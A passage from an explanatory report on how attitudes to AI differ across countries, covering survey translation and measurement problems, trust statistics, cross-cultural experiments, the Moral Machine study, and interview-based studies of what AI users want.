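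Translation also distorts survey results. The French word *excité* and the Spanish *excitado* can suggest agitation or sexual arousal, so a translator may choose a word closer to "enthusiastic", a slightly different feeling. This could contribute to the gap between English-speaking and continental European countries in surveys that ask about excitement. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because YouGov also found one when it asked about benefits and drawbacks, which are easier to translate.

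All these problems are failures of measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer makes the requirement clearer:

answer = starting point + (slope × attitude) + chance

The researcher wants to measure the attitude. The slope is how much the answer changes with the attitude, and the starting point is the answer a person with a neutral attitude tends to give. Suppose two countries have the same attitudes, but the word for "worried" is milder in one language and raises the starting point there by half a point on a five-point scale. The national averages will then differ by half a point.

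Researchers can test whether answers are comparable across countries by asking several questions about the same attitude. They first check whether the questions group together in the same way in each country, then whether a given difference in attitude changes the answers by the same amount, and finally whether people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. It is safe to compare country averages only if all three hold.

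Tests of this kind on attitudes to AI have been modest in scope. Sindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the attitude towards artificial intelligence*, gave a five-question scale to people in Germany, China and Britain, though only 84 of the participants were British. The questions formed similar groups in all three countries, one for acceptance of AI and one for fear of it. This suggests acceptance and fear are meaningful ideas in each country, but it doesn't establish that the same score represents the same amount of fear in each.

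The headline figures from Pew and the World Risk Poll each come from a single question, so researchers can't run the full test on them. The best substitute is to check whether a country ranks similarly when pollsters ask about AI in very different ways. The United States largely does. Americans were less hopeful than Northern and Western Europeans in the World Risk Poll, more nervous than average in the Ipsos survey, more concerned than most publics in Pew's, and more worried than average about jobs in the ISSP. A single quirk of wording or translation is unlikely to have produced all four results.

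South Koreans are also consistently at ease with AI in general, though not with its effect on jobs. Results from poorer countries are much less consistent. Eastern Africans and Southern Asians leaned towards fear in 2021, Ghanaians and Nigerians were more excited than concerned in 2026, and Filipinos were the most worried public in the ISSP on all three of its questions about AI.

### Small shares and large gaps

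Bautista and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in attitudes lies between countries, using answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Only 5% to 7% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis that found a similarly small share, 1% to 7%, for individual answers about work values.

Countries can differ widely even when these figures are so small. The percentage of people worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with an average of 60%. In the United States it was 68%. Some arithmetic shows how the small shares and the large gaps are both correct.

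Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which works with log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of a share *p* are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). For 60%, that is the logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4, or about 0.41. The model treats each person's tendency to worry as the sum of a part shared by the whole country and a personal part. It fixes the variance of the personal part at π² / 3, or about 3.29. If *V* is the variance between countries, then the intraclass correlation is:

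*V* / (*V* + 3.29)

For an intraclass correlation of 0.06, in the middle of the ISSP's range, *V* has to be 0.21. The standard deviation between countries is the square root of that, about 0.46. Adding it to or subtracting it from 0.41 and turning the results back into percentages gives the following:

| Position of the country | Log-odds | Share worried |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | −0.51 | 37% |
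| One below | −0.05 | 49% |
| Average | 0.41 | 60% |
| One above | 0.86 | 70% |
| Two above | 1.32 | 79% |

Two fairly ordinary countries, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below, are 21 points apart, and in one of them most people are worried. Finland and the Philippines, the two extremes, are about as far from the average as one would expect among 29 countries.

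Individuals remain hard to predict. If you pick one person at random from the country where 70% are worried and another from the country where 49% are, about half the time both will be worried or neither will. In 36% of pairs, only the person from the more worried country will be worried, and in 14% only the other person will.

The figure of 5% to 7% could be too low for the world as a whole. Of the 29 countries in the ISSP, 19 are European, only South Africa is African, and none are Latin American, so the survey leaves out many of the places where the World Risk Poll found the greatest fear. Random changes in people's answers also lower the figure. Someone who answers "somewhat worried" today and "neither" next week adds to the variation within their country, although their opinion hasn't really changed. If half of the variation within countries were such noise, removing it would raise an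 intraclass correlation of 6% to 6 / (6 + 47), or about 11%.

Timing could push the figure in the other direction. The participating institutions collected their answers between late 2022 and early 2026, while ChatGPT was spreading around the world. Some of the apparent difference between two countries may exist only because people in them answered in different years.

A country's position can also depend on which use of AI people are asked about. Americans worry more than average about jobs and driverless cars but are close to the average on robotic surgery. On some uses, most people agree wherever they live. In the World Risk Poll, only 27% of people worldwide said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, and the share did not exceed 45% in any country.

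Differences between groups in the same country can be as large as those between regions. In Norway, Denmark and Sweden, which are among the most hopeful countries, people who had experienced discrimination over their sex, skin colour, race or nationality were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect AI to do mostly harm. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. That 18-point gap is slightly larger than the 16-point gap between the United States (32%) and Northern and Western Europe (48%).

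Part of the difference between the United States and Europe may therefore arise because a larger share of Americans are religious. Religion was important to 58% of Americans but only 31% of Northern and Western Europeans. If the American share fell to 31% and each group of Americans kept its present views, the proportion of Americans expecting AI to mostly help would rise by 0.27 × 18, or about 5 points, leaving 11 points of the difference.

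## Do wealth, institutions or culture explain who trusts automated systems?

People in poorer countries are more likely to say they trust AI, but wealth alone does not explain the differences between countries. Norway, Singapore, Finland and Japan are all rich, yet Norwegians and Singaporeans are about twice as likely to trust AI as Finns and Japanese are. Confidence in the organisations that build and regulate AI is more closely linked to trust, though people who like AI may think well of everyone involved in it. The usual measures of national culture have so far predicted very little. In experiments, the people who say they trust a machine least do not always rely on it least.

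### Stated trust in 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, the largest international study of trust in AI. They used online panels with at least 1,000 respondents per country between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated how willing they were to rely on AI systems' output and to share information with them, and those at least "somewhat willing" counted as trusting AI. On that measure, 57% of respondents in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

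| Country | Type of economy | Trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | emerging | 79% |
| India | emerging | 76% |
| China | emerging | 68% |
| United Arab Emirates | emerging | 65% |
| Turkey | emerging | 56% |
| Norway | advanced | 54% |
| Singapore | advanced | 50% |
| Greece | advanced | 46% |
| South Korea | advanced | 44% |
| United States | advanced | 41% |
| Poland | emerging | 41% |
| Japan | advanced | 28% |
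| Finland | advanced | 25% |

People in emerging and advanced economies differ more in the benefits they expect from AI than in their concern about its risks. Similar shares were concerned about the risks, at 78% in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones. But 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits, compared with 79% in advanced economies, and 82% said they had already experienced or seen some, compared with 65%.

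Japan and Finland come last here, although both were among the most hopeful countries in the 2021 World Risk Poll. Part of Japan's result may come from how Gillespie and colleagues counted answers. They did not count unsure people as trusting AI, but they did count "moderately" worried people as worried. Someone who prefers the middle of every scale would therefore appear both distrustful and worried. That might help explain why 70% of Japanese respondents were worried in this study, while only 31% told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous.

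But a fixed habit of answering survey questions a certain way can't explain why the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in late 2022 to 21% two years later.

### What people do with a machine

Few experiments have compared countries on both how much people say they trust a machine and how much they rely on it. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues had 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey control five simulated drones. A computer aid marked possible targets, and the students could look at a sharper image before deciding whether to attack. Before the task, the Americans averaged 3.69 on a five-point scale of trust in automation, the Taiwanese 3.48 and the Turks 3.26.

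These differences did not carry over straightforwardly to behaviour. Nationality had no clear effect on how often students went along with the aid's alarms. Compliance depended much more on the aid's accuracy, which was 80% for some students and 60% for others. With the other factors held constant, accuracy accounted for 77% of the remaining variation in compliance, compared with 0.3% for nationality.

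The Turkish students had expressed the least trust, yet they checked the sharper image least often (42% of the time, compared with 48% for Americans and 51% for Taiwanese). After the aid made its first mistake, they wrongly followed it 45% of the time, compared with about a third for the other two groups. A survey of trust alone would therefore have made them look more cautious than they were.

The same students also had to keep their drones from colliding. Chien, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned some of them a planner that suggested new routes without showing why they were needed. Others had the same planner, but with the danger marked on the map. When the danger was not marked, Taiwanese students accepted about 11 new routes on average, and the Americans and Turks about five. When it was marked, the Taiwanese accepted about 15 and the Americans and Turks about 13, and the difference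 between countries was no longer statistically significant.

Chien and colleagues had predicted the Taiwanese result from a theory that divides societies into three types. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, people's sense of worth comes from within, and they tend to trust strangers until given a reason not to. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, it depends on their standing in a stable hierarchy, so they may accept a machine's advice as they would a superior's. In "honour" cultures such as Turkey, people must defend their reputation, which makes them slow to trust.

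The students differed in other ways too. The Americans studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turks spent about 18 hours a week on a computer, the Americans 25 and the Taiwanese 31. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences as causes. They also found that the correlation between trust and acceptance of unexplained routes was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan. But each figure is based on only about 30 students, so even the gap between Turkey and Taiwan could be due to chance.

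We can be more confident about the effect of showing the reason, because the researchers assigned the displays at random. A designer who wants people in all three countries to use a route planner would probably do better to mark the danger on the map than to tailor the product to each culture.

### Cameras, judges and doctors

People in different countries can also agree about a technology until AI is added to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watched the footage. In the second, AI analysed it and passed violations to officers. The third added roadside screens showing offenders' faces and names. The table gives the average acceptance of each, on a scale from 1 to 7, among the 601 people in the analysis.

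| Type of surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Every participant rated all three systems, so a general habit of agreeing, or a reluctance to criticise the police, should have raised Chinese ratings of ordinary cameras as well. Neither did, which suggests that the disagreement is about AI. The sample is weaker than the design, because Wang and colleagues found many participants through acquaintances and online platforms. They also offered the questionnaire only in English and Chinese, so most Europeans in the study must have been comfortable reading English. The study measured what people said about pictures and descriptions, not how they behave on a street with cameras.

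In a larger study, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. But AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

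To test whether chance could explain the differences between countries, Dong and colleagues made up 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. The variance in average fear across the imaginary countries ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 across the real countries, which is far more than chance would produce.

A country's position changes so much from study to study that an explanation of trust that fits Turkey or India in one may well fail in the next. Turkish students were the least trusting in the drone experiment, but Turks were among the least afraid of AI in these six jobs, and 56% of them trusted AI in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Indians were among the most trusting in that survey but among the most afraid of AI in these six jobs.

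### Averages can mislead about individuals

Most explanations of these differences start from a correlation between national averages, such as the tendency of people in richer countries to trust AI less. Individual income can show the opposite pattern. Among all the people Gillespie and colleagues questioned, 69% of those with high incomes trusted AI, compared with 32% of those with low incomes.

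Both patterns can be true at once. The figures in this example are invented, except for the national totals, which match the real averages for advanced and emerging economies.

| | High earners, as a share of the population | Trust among high earners | Trust among everyone else | Trust in the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 70% | 45% | 25% | 39% |
| Poorer country | 20% | 73% | 53% | 57% |

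High earners are 20 points more trusting than their neighbours in both countries, yet the richer country is 18 points less trusting overall. Something other than personal income must lower trust throughout the richer country. It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from the last column that money makes people distrustful, since that assumes a relationship between group averages also holds between individuals.

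A relationship can also look much stronger between group averages than between individuals. Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. They asked people how much of eight qualities, including warmth, fairness, sincerity and competence, a good judge or doctor should have, and how much of each AI could ever have. They then counted how many of these qualities people thought AI could have at the required level.

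Each additional quality lowered a person's fear by only about one point out of 100, and the count explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, the count explained 40% of the variation in those averages. Averaging cancels out most of what makes individuals differ, so a weak influence can stand out. Much of the 40% also comes from differences between jobs rather than countries, and the figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for some jobs causing more fear everywhere. Their theory may help to predict whether a country will object to AI doctors, but it would be almost useless for predicting a particular patient's reaction.

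### Income and expected gains

Melbourne Business School suggests that trust in AI may be high in emerging economies because people there expect to gain more from it. A village without a doctor, for example, benefits more from a diagnostic program than a city with several hospitals does.

The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, finds a similar pattern in Ipsos polling for Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Every country with a yearly income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The website also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, where those in more developed countries had lower expectations of AI's economic effects. The study suggests three possible reasons. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills, workers in richer countries may know more about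 the dangers of information technology, and recent AI automates the kind of service work that is more common in richer countries.

The Economics Observatory points out that Singapore is an exception because it is both rich and optimistic. The United Arab Emirates is a less obvious exception. Gillespie and colleagues class it as an emerging economy, following the International Monetary Fund, but it has a higher income per person than Japan and more than twice Japan's level of trust. Differences in wealth therefore can't explain all of the gap in trust between "emerging" and "advanced" economies.

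Timing is also a problem for the expected-gains explanation. People in poor regions were the most wary of AI in the 2021 World Risk Poll, and global wealth rankings have hardly changed since then. The explanation therefore holds only if people in these regions now see more to gain from AI than they did in 2021. That is plausible, but nobody has tracked the same people over that period.

The workers' study covers 14,000 people but only 31 levels of national development, so its size helps less than it seems to. Countries at different levels also differ in age, schooling, politics and much else, and adding another 14,000 workers from the same countries would not separate these causes.

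### Confidence in governments and companies

People may trust AI because they trust whoever builds and regulates it. Gillespie and colleagues tested this with a statistical model of individual answers. The strongest predictor of trust combined two beliefs: that current laws make AI safe, and that governments, technology companies and other organisations will use AI in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with −0.08 for concern about risks. Together, the predictors explained 79% of the variation in trust.

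That figure is unusually high for survey data, probably in part because the questions overlap. Believing that technology companies will develop AI in the public's best interests is close to trusting AI. The same people also answered all the questions in one sitting, so a generally cheerful respondent would score high on both measures. Causation may also run the other way, with people who enjoy using AI concluding that the rules must be adequate.

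Comparisons between countries give mixed support to the idea that people trust AI more when they trust their country to regulate it. India fits well, since Indians trust AI and, as Pew found, also trust their country to regulate it. But Greeks were half as likely as Americans to trust their country to regulate AI, yet slightly more likely to trust AI itself.

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while opinion on whether the laws were adequate did not change overall. Views of regulation therefore can't explain why trust fell, though they may help to explain why some people trust AI more than others.

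### Familiarity and jobs

Using AI might make people comfortable with it. In emerging economies, 80% of people used it regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Employees who used AI more often at work also trusted it more at work (a correlation of 0.46). But people are more likely to use a tool they already trust, so the correlation does not show whether use or trust came first.

Use does not reliably create trust. After 2022, the share of employees using AI at work in the 17 countries rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on it fell. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that users learned what AI does badly as well as what it does well. Lee and See would call this better calibration, and falling trust in a country may simply reflect such learning.

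Wang and colleagues suggest that people in the three regions agree about ordinary traffic cameras because all three regions have had them for decades. If so, Europeans and Americans may come to accept AI cameras as they become common. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how much experience their respondents had with either kind of camera.

The threat AI poses to jobs may explain worry about work, but it predicts trust in AI poorly. Trust is lower in rich countries, which fits the World Bank's finding in *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* that AI is more likely to affect jobs in high-income countries than in low-income ones. But Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% of people in emerging economies had experienced or seen job losses due to AI, compared with 34% in advanced economies. Job loss was also the greatest concern, or equal greatest, in China, Egypt,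 Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, yet more than 60% of people in each country trusted AI, compared with 41% of Americans. South Koreans also trust AI slightly more than Americans do, although an even larger share of them expects it to reduce the number of jobs.

### Culture, fiction and religion

Many researchers describe national cultures with scores devised by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One score, uncertainty avoidance, measures how threatened people feel by unknown situations, so a higher score should mean less trust in an unfamiliar machine. Initial trust in the drone experiment followed this order, and was highest in the United States (which scores 46), lower in Taiwan (69) and lowest in Turkey (85).

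But any score has a one in six chance of putting three countries in the right order by luck. Power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, puts them in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters, if either does. Japan's high score for uncertainty avoidance and Singapore's very low one also fit the theory. But Finland, which trusts AI least of all, scores near the middle, and Turks trust AI more than Americans do in the 47-country survey.

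Researchers have used individualism to predict opposite results. Chien and colleagues expected more trust from Americans because people in individualistic dignity cultures are quick to trust. Wang and colleagues suggest that individualists are less willing to accept AI surveillance because they value privacy and autonomy. Both ideas are reasonable, and the two studies covered different uses of AI. But if high individualism can explain both high and low trust, it explains little until researchers specify in advance when to expect each. Theories about how people in different cultures see themselves may be more useful for explaining what they want from AI than whether they trust it.

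Dong and colleagues tested whether 11 national measures correlated with fear of AI in each of the six jobs they studied. The measures included income, the rule of law, religiosity and five of Hofstede's scores, among them individualism but not uncertainty avoidance. None of the 66 correlations was statistically significant, even though about three would normally be significant by chance. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate effects of income or culture.

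In *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede’s cultural dimensions*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016) examined personality and cultural values in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, and found that differences between individuals also affected trust within all three cultures.

Hardly any evidence supports the popular idea that fiction explains national differences in trust. Wang and colleagues suggest that Western scepticism may come from Western stories in which AI rebels against people or replaces them, but they did not ask what anyone had read or watched. Such stories can't be the whole cause, because audiences in Singapore and India have seen the same Hollywood films. A proper test would compare people in one country who grew up with different stories, or show people different stories and measure their trust some time later.

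Religion comes up mainly in explanations of Japanese attitudes to robots. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit natural things and even man-made objects, and some writers believe this makes Japanese people comfortable with robots. Critics reply that Japanese governments and companies spent decades promoting robots, and that the religious explanation stereotypes a varied public.

The survey evidence offers little support for the religious account. The three least fearful countries in the study by Dong and colleagues were Japan, mostly Muslim Turkey and officially atheist China. Dong and colleagues also cite research in which people in Japan and Singapore doubted whether an AI preacher's faith was credible. The share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI fell by half between 2022 and 2024, although Japan's religious traditions did not change in that time.

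## Do people in different countries want different things from AI?

People in many countries want AI to do useful work, stay under human control and be used openly. They disagree more about whether an AI should have feelings or act on its own initiative, and about whom it should protect when it can't protect everyone. Different values may explain some of this disagreement, but much of it is between people who value the same things and rank them differently, or who live in places where different things are scarce. Few studies of these questions cover more than a handful of countries, and the largest relied on volunteers.

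### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked European American, African American and Chinese adults to describe their ideal AI. The researchers started from a theory about how people see themselves. In the independent view, common among European Americans, a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them to reach their own goals. In the interdependent view, common in China, a person is closely connected to other people and their surroundings, and adjusts to them.

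Ge and colleagues reasoned that AI is part of a person's surroundings. They therefore expected people with an independent view to want to control it, and people with an interdependent view to want a connection with it and be more willing to let it influence them. Because earlier research had found both views among African Americans, they expected this group's answers to fall in between.

A pilot study tested the starting assumption by showing participants pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows indicating how strongly each influenced the other, and asking them to pick the ideal. On a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The difference between the two American groups was small enough that it could be due to chance.

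The main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as a home manager, a tutor or a monitor of endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it. They then made nine choices, each between two descriptions of an ideal AI. The table gives the average ratings and the results of four of the nine choices.

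| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should need care from people as well as give it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should set the terms on which it interacts with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

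Across the nine choices, European Americans picked the AI with more capacity to influence people 24% of the time, African Americans 36% and Chinese participants 68%. Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in this measure, 17% of the variation in the importance of connection and 5% in the importance of control. The 33% and 17% are far above the 5% to 7% that Bautista and colleagues found for worry about AI. But Ge and colleagues chose three groups they expected to differ, which tends to produce larger figures than a comparison of 29 countries.

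All three groups wanted control, and even the Chinese average was well above the middle of the scale. They disagreed much more about connection, which European Americans on average considered fairly unimportant. Differences in how the groups use rating scales don't easily explain this. A tendency to agree would have raised Chinese ratings of control as well as connection, and a preference for the middle of the scale would have pulled their connection rating down towards 3.

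The samples were small and differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The groups' answers still differed after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain this. They also don't know whether people would treat a real product the way their answers suggest.

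The explanation for these differences is less certain than the differences themselves. Ge and colleagues measured views of the self in the pilot and wishes about AI in the main study, so they can't show that people who feel more connected to their surroundings are also more likely to want a connection with AI. Ratings of control and connection also accounted for less than half of the difference in how influential European American and Chinese participants wanted AI to be.

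The African American results show that a national average can hide large differences between groups within a country. African Americans' average score for wanting connection with AI was more than 40% of the way from the European American average to the Chinese average, although both American groups live under the same government and can buy the same products.

### Whom should a driverless car save?

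The largest study of what people want from machines, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), is about a situation that few of them will ever face. In its online game, a driverless car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups. The player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million such decisions, in ten languages.

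The game varied nine things: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Because it mixed them at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered:

strength of a preference = (chance of being spared with the feature) − (chance of being spared with its opposite)

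For age, the result was 0.49, which means that when players had to choose between young and old, they spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. A result of zero would have meant that age made no difference.

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak. Nearly half a million players also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for example, favoured sparing women, but less strongly than women did.

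Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, including Orthodox Christian countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some former French territories, so which countries count as "the West" depends on the question being studied.

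Players in the Eastern cluster favoured young people and high-status people much less strongly than players elsewhere did, while players in the Southern cluster favoured both more strongly. Southern players also favoured women and fit people especially strongly, and favoured humans over pets less strongly than others did. The clusters barely differed in how strongly they favoured pedestrians and people crossing legally.

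These are differences of degree. Before clustering the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference so that a country's score showed how far it was from the average country. A country can therefore score well below average in its preference for the young even if its respondents spare them most of the time.

The differences correlate with some features of societies. Players in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, and those in more collectivist countries, where respect for older people is often greater, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Players in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). As with trust, correlations between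 national averages do not show why individual players chose as they did.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the game did not let players say that a car should ignore such features. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to answer with or without that option. Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those who could also ask for equal treatment did so.

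In a further study, 89.9% of Americans preferred a self-driving car that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considered age, gender and status. In 2017, Germany's official ethics commission had similarly ruled out distinctions based on personal features, including age.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new option was the only one without the word "kill". They suggested that fewer people would have chosen it if it had said that the car should kill children and the elderly indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

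Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each preference, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Most of the slider results agreed with those from the game. Players still favoured humans, the greater number, the young and people crossing legally, while equal treatment was the most common answer on gender and fitness. On social status, players had favoured the rich in the game but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's decisions, which may have kept some answers away from the middle, but the pattern was the same among players who had moved the slider in question.

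There is good evidence that people want cars to save more lives, but poor evidence that they want cars to favour women or the rich. The clusters differ on both, but the Southern preference for women may show only how people break a tie when the game forces them to. Bigman and Gray can't settle that, because they surveyed only people in the United States and Britain.

The players were also volunteers who found the game online. Awad and colleagues accept that they may not be representative of their countries' populations, but argue that unreliable data would not line up so well with established cultural regions and economic statistics. This is a fair reason to think the differences are not just noise, but it is weaker evidence of how large they are. Some countries had barely a hundred players. Internet users in Lagos and Toronto may also resemble each other more than the general populations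 of Nigeria and Canada do, in which case the results understate how much people in different countries disagree.

### What Claude users hope for

Open questions let people raise wishes that a researcher would not have thought to list. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview over one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages, following up on their answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories.

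The most common wish was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14%) and help organising life (14%). Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what it would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. Regions differed on some wishes and worries, though usually by only a few percentage points.

| Wish or worry | All interviewees | Regions that stood out |
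|---|---|---|
| Wish: personal growth or wellbeing | 14% | East Asia 19% |
| Wish: financial independence | 10% | East Asia 15% |
| Wish: learning | 8% | Central Asia 14%, South Asia 13% |
| Worry: weak rules and oversight | 15% | Oceania 19%, North America 18%, East Asia 12% |
| Worry: surveillance and privacy | 13% | Western Europe 17%, East Asia 7% |

Anthropic's East Asian interviewees worried less than others about who controls AI and more about what using it would do to them, such as weakening their ability to think. Their interest in personal growth does not clearly support Ge and colleagues' finding about connection, because the personal growth category ranges from physical health to companionship. Anthropic also does not offer Claude in China, so these interviewees come from a different population than the one Ge and colleagues studied.

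Many regional differences in what people want from AI seem to reflect what they lack more than what they value. An Indian student said their professor taught 60 people and had no patience for many questions, but AI would answer at two in the morning. A Ugandan entrepreneur said funding was very hard to get from Africa. People in North America and Oceania more often wanted help with busy lives. An American with a private tutor may value education just as much as the Indian student but never think to ask AI for it.

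Users also disagreed about how a chatbot should treat them. About 12% worried that AI was too restricted, and 11% that it was too agreeable and failed to push back when people were wrong. One American feared that AI would become "too timid", while another said that Claude had encouraged a false view of their family. Making a model franker could satisfy both, but simply making it more permissive or more cautious could not.

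These interviews reached people who already used one company's chatbot and were willing to talk to it about AI, so they missed anyone who lacked internet access or had tried AI and given it up. In every country, at least 60% of interviewees were positive about AI overall, whereas Pew found no country where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited. About half of the interviewees lived in North America, Western Europe or Oceania. Only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Central Asian figures come from a few hundred people at most. Since Claude asked the questions and classified the answers, some regional differences may reflect how well it interprets different languages.

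### What most people ask for

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public opinion on AI, has tried to reach a broader public through its Global Dialogues, an online exercise in which people answer questions and explain their views. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*. The project recruits each sample to resemble the world's population.

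A typical round of the Global Dialogues has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project told a reader, or an average of 14 per country. If half of 14 randomly chosen people want something, the true national share could easily be anywhere between 24% and 76%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a later round, on the economic future people want from AI, that had the same limitation, with 1,041 participants in 64 countries. The Global Dialogues can therefore help show what people around the world want, but not how people in one country differ from people in another.

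One round covered AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying on a person's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants liked the convenience but would not give up control for it. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the companies that build it primarily responsible, ahead of users and regulators.

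Control is the most common wish across these studies. All three of Ge and colleagues' groups considered it important, and in Anthropic's interviews the loss of human autonomy was among the leading worries in nearly every region. But people may disagree about what control requires. One person may want to approve every purchase an agent makes, while another may only want to be able to cancel it afterwards.

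People in many countries also want to know when a company uses AI. In 2025, Ipsos found that 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose it, including 40% who agreed strongly. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by YouGov and the media-monitoring company Meltwater in which 86% of people wanted brands to disclose content made with generative AI. Although the headline calls it global, that survey covered only Singapore and six Western countries.

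Wording alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities, but neither question asked whether people would still want disclosure if it meant higher prices or a label on every email that a company had drafted with AI. Countries that agree on the principle might disagree about whether to accept those drawbacks.

People are more divided over intimacy with AI. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that nearly one in five participants in the Global Dialogues found a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough. Far fewer people actively seek it. In Anthropic's interviews, romantic connection made up 5% of the wishes for personal growth or wellbeing, and less than 1% of all wishes.

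### Different values or different priorities?

Two publics can want different AI systems without having different values. Suppose that people care about only two things in an AI, control and connection, and judge it like this:

overall score = (weight on control × control) + (weight on connection × connection)

They are choosing between a plain tool, which scores 5 for control and 2 for connection, and a companion, which scores 5 for connection. They may disagree about how easy the companion is to control. The figures are invented.

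| Public | Weight on control | Weight on connection | Control score they give the companion | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

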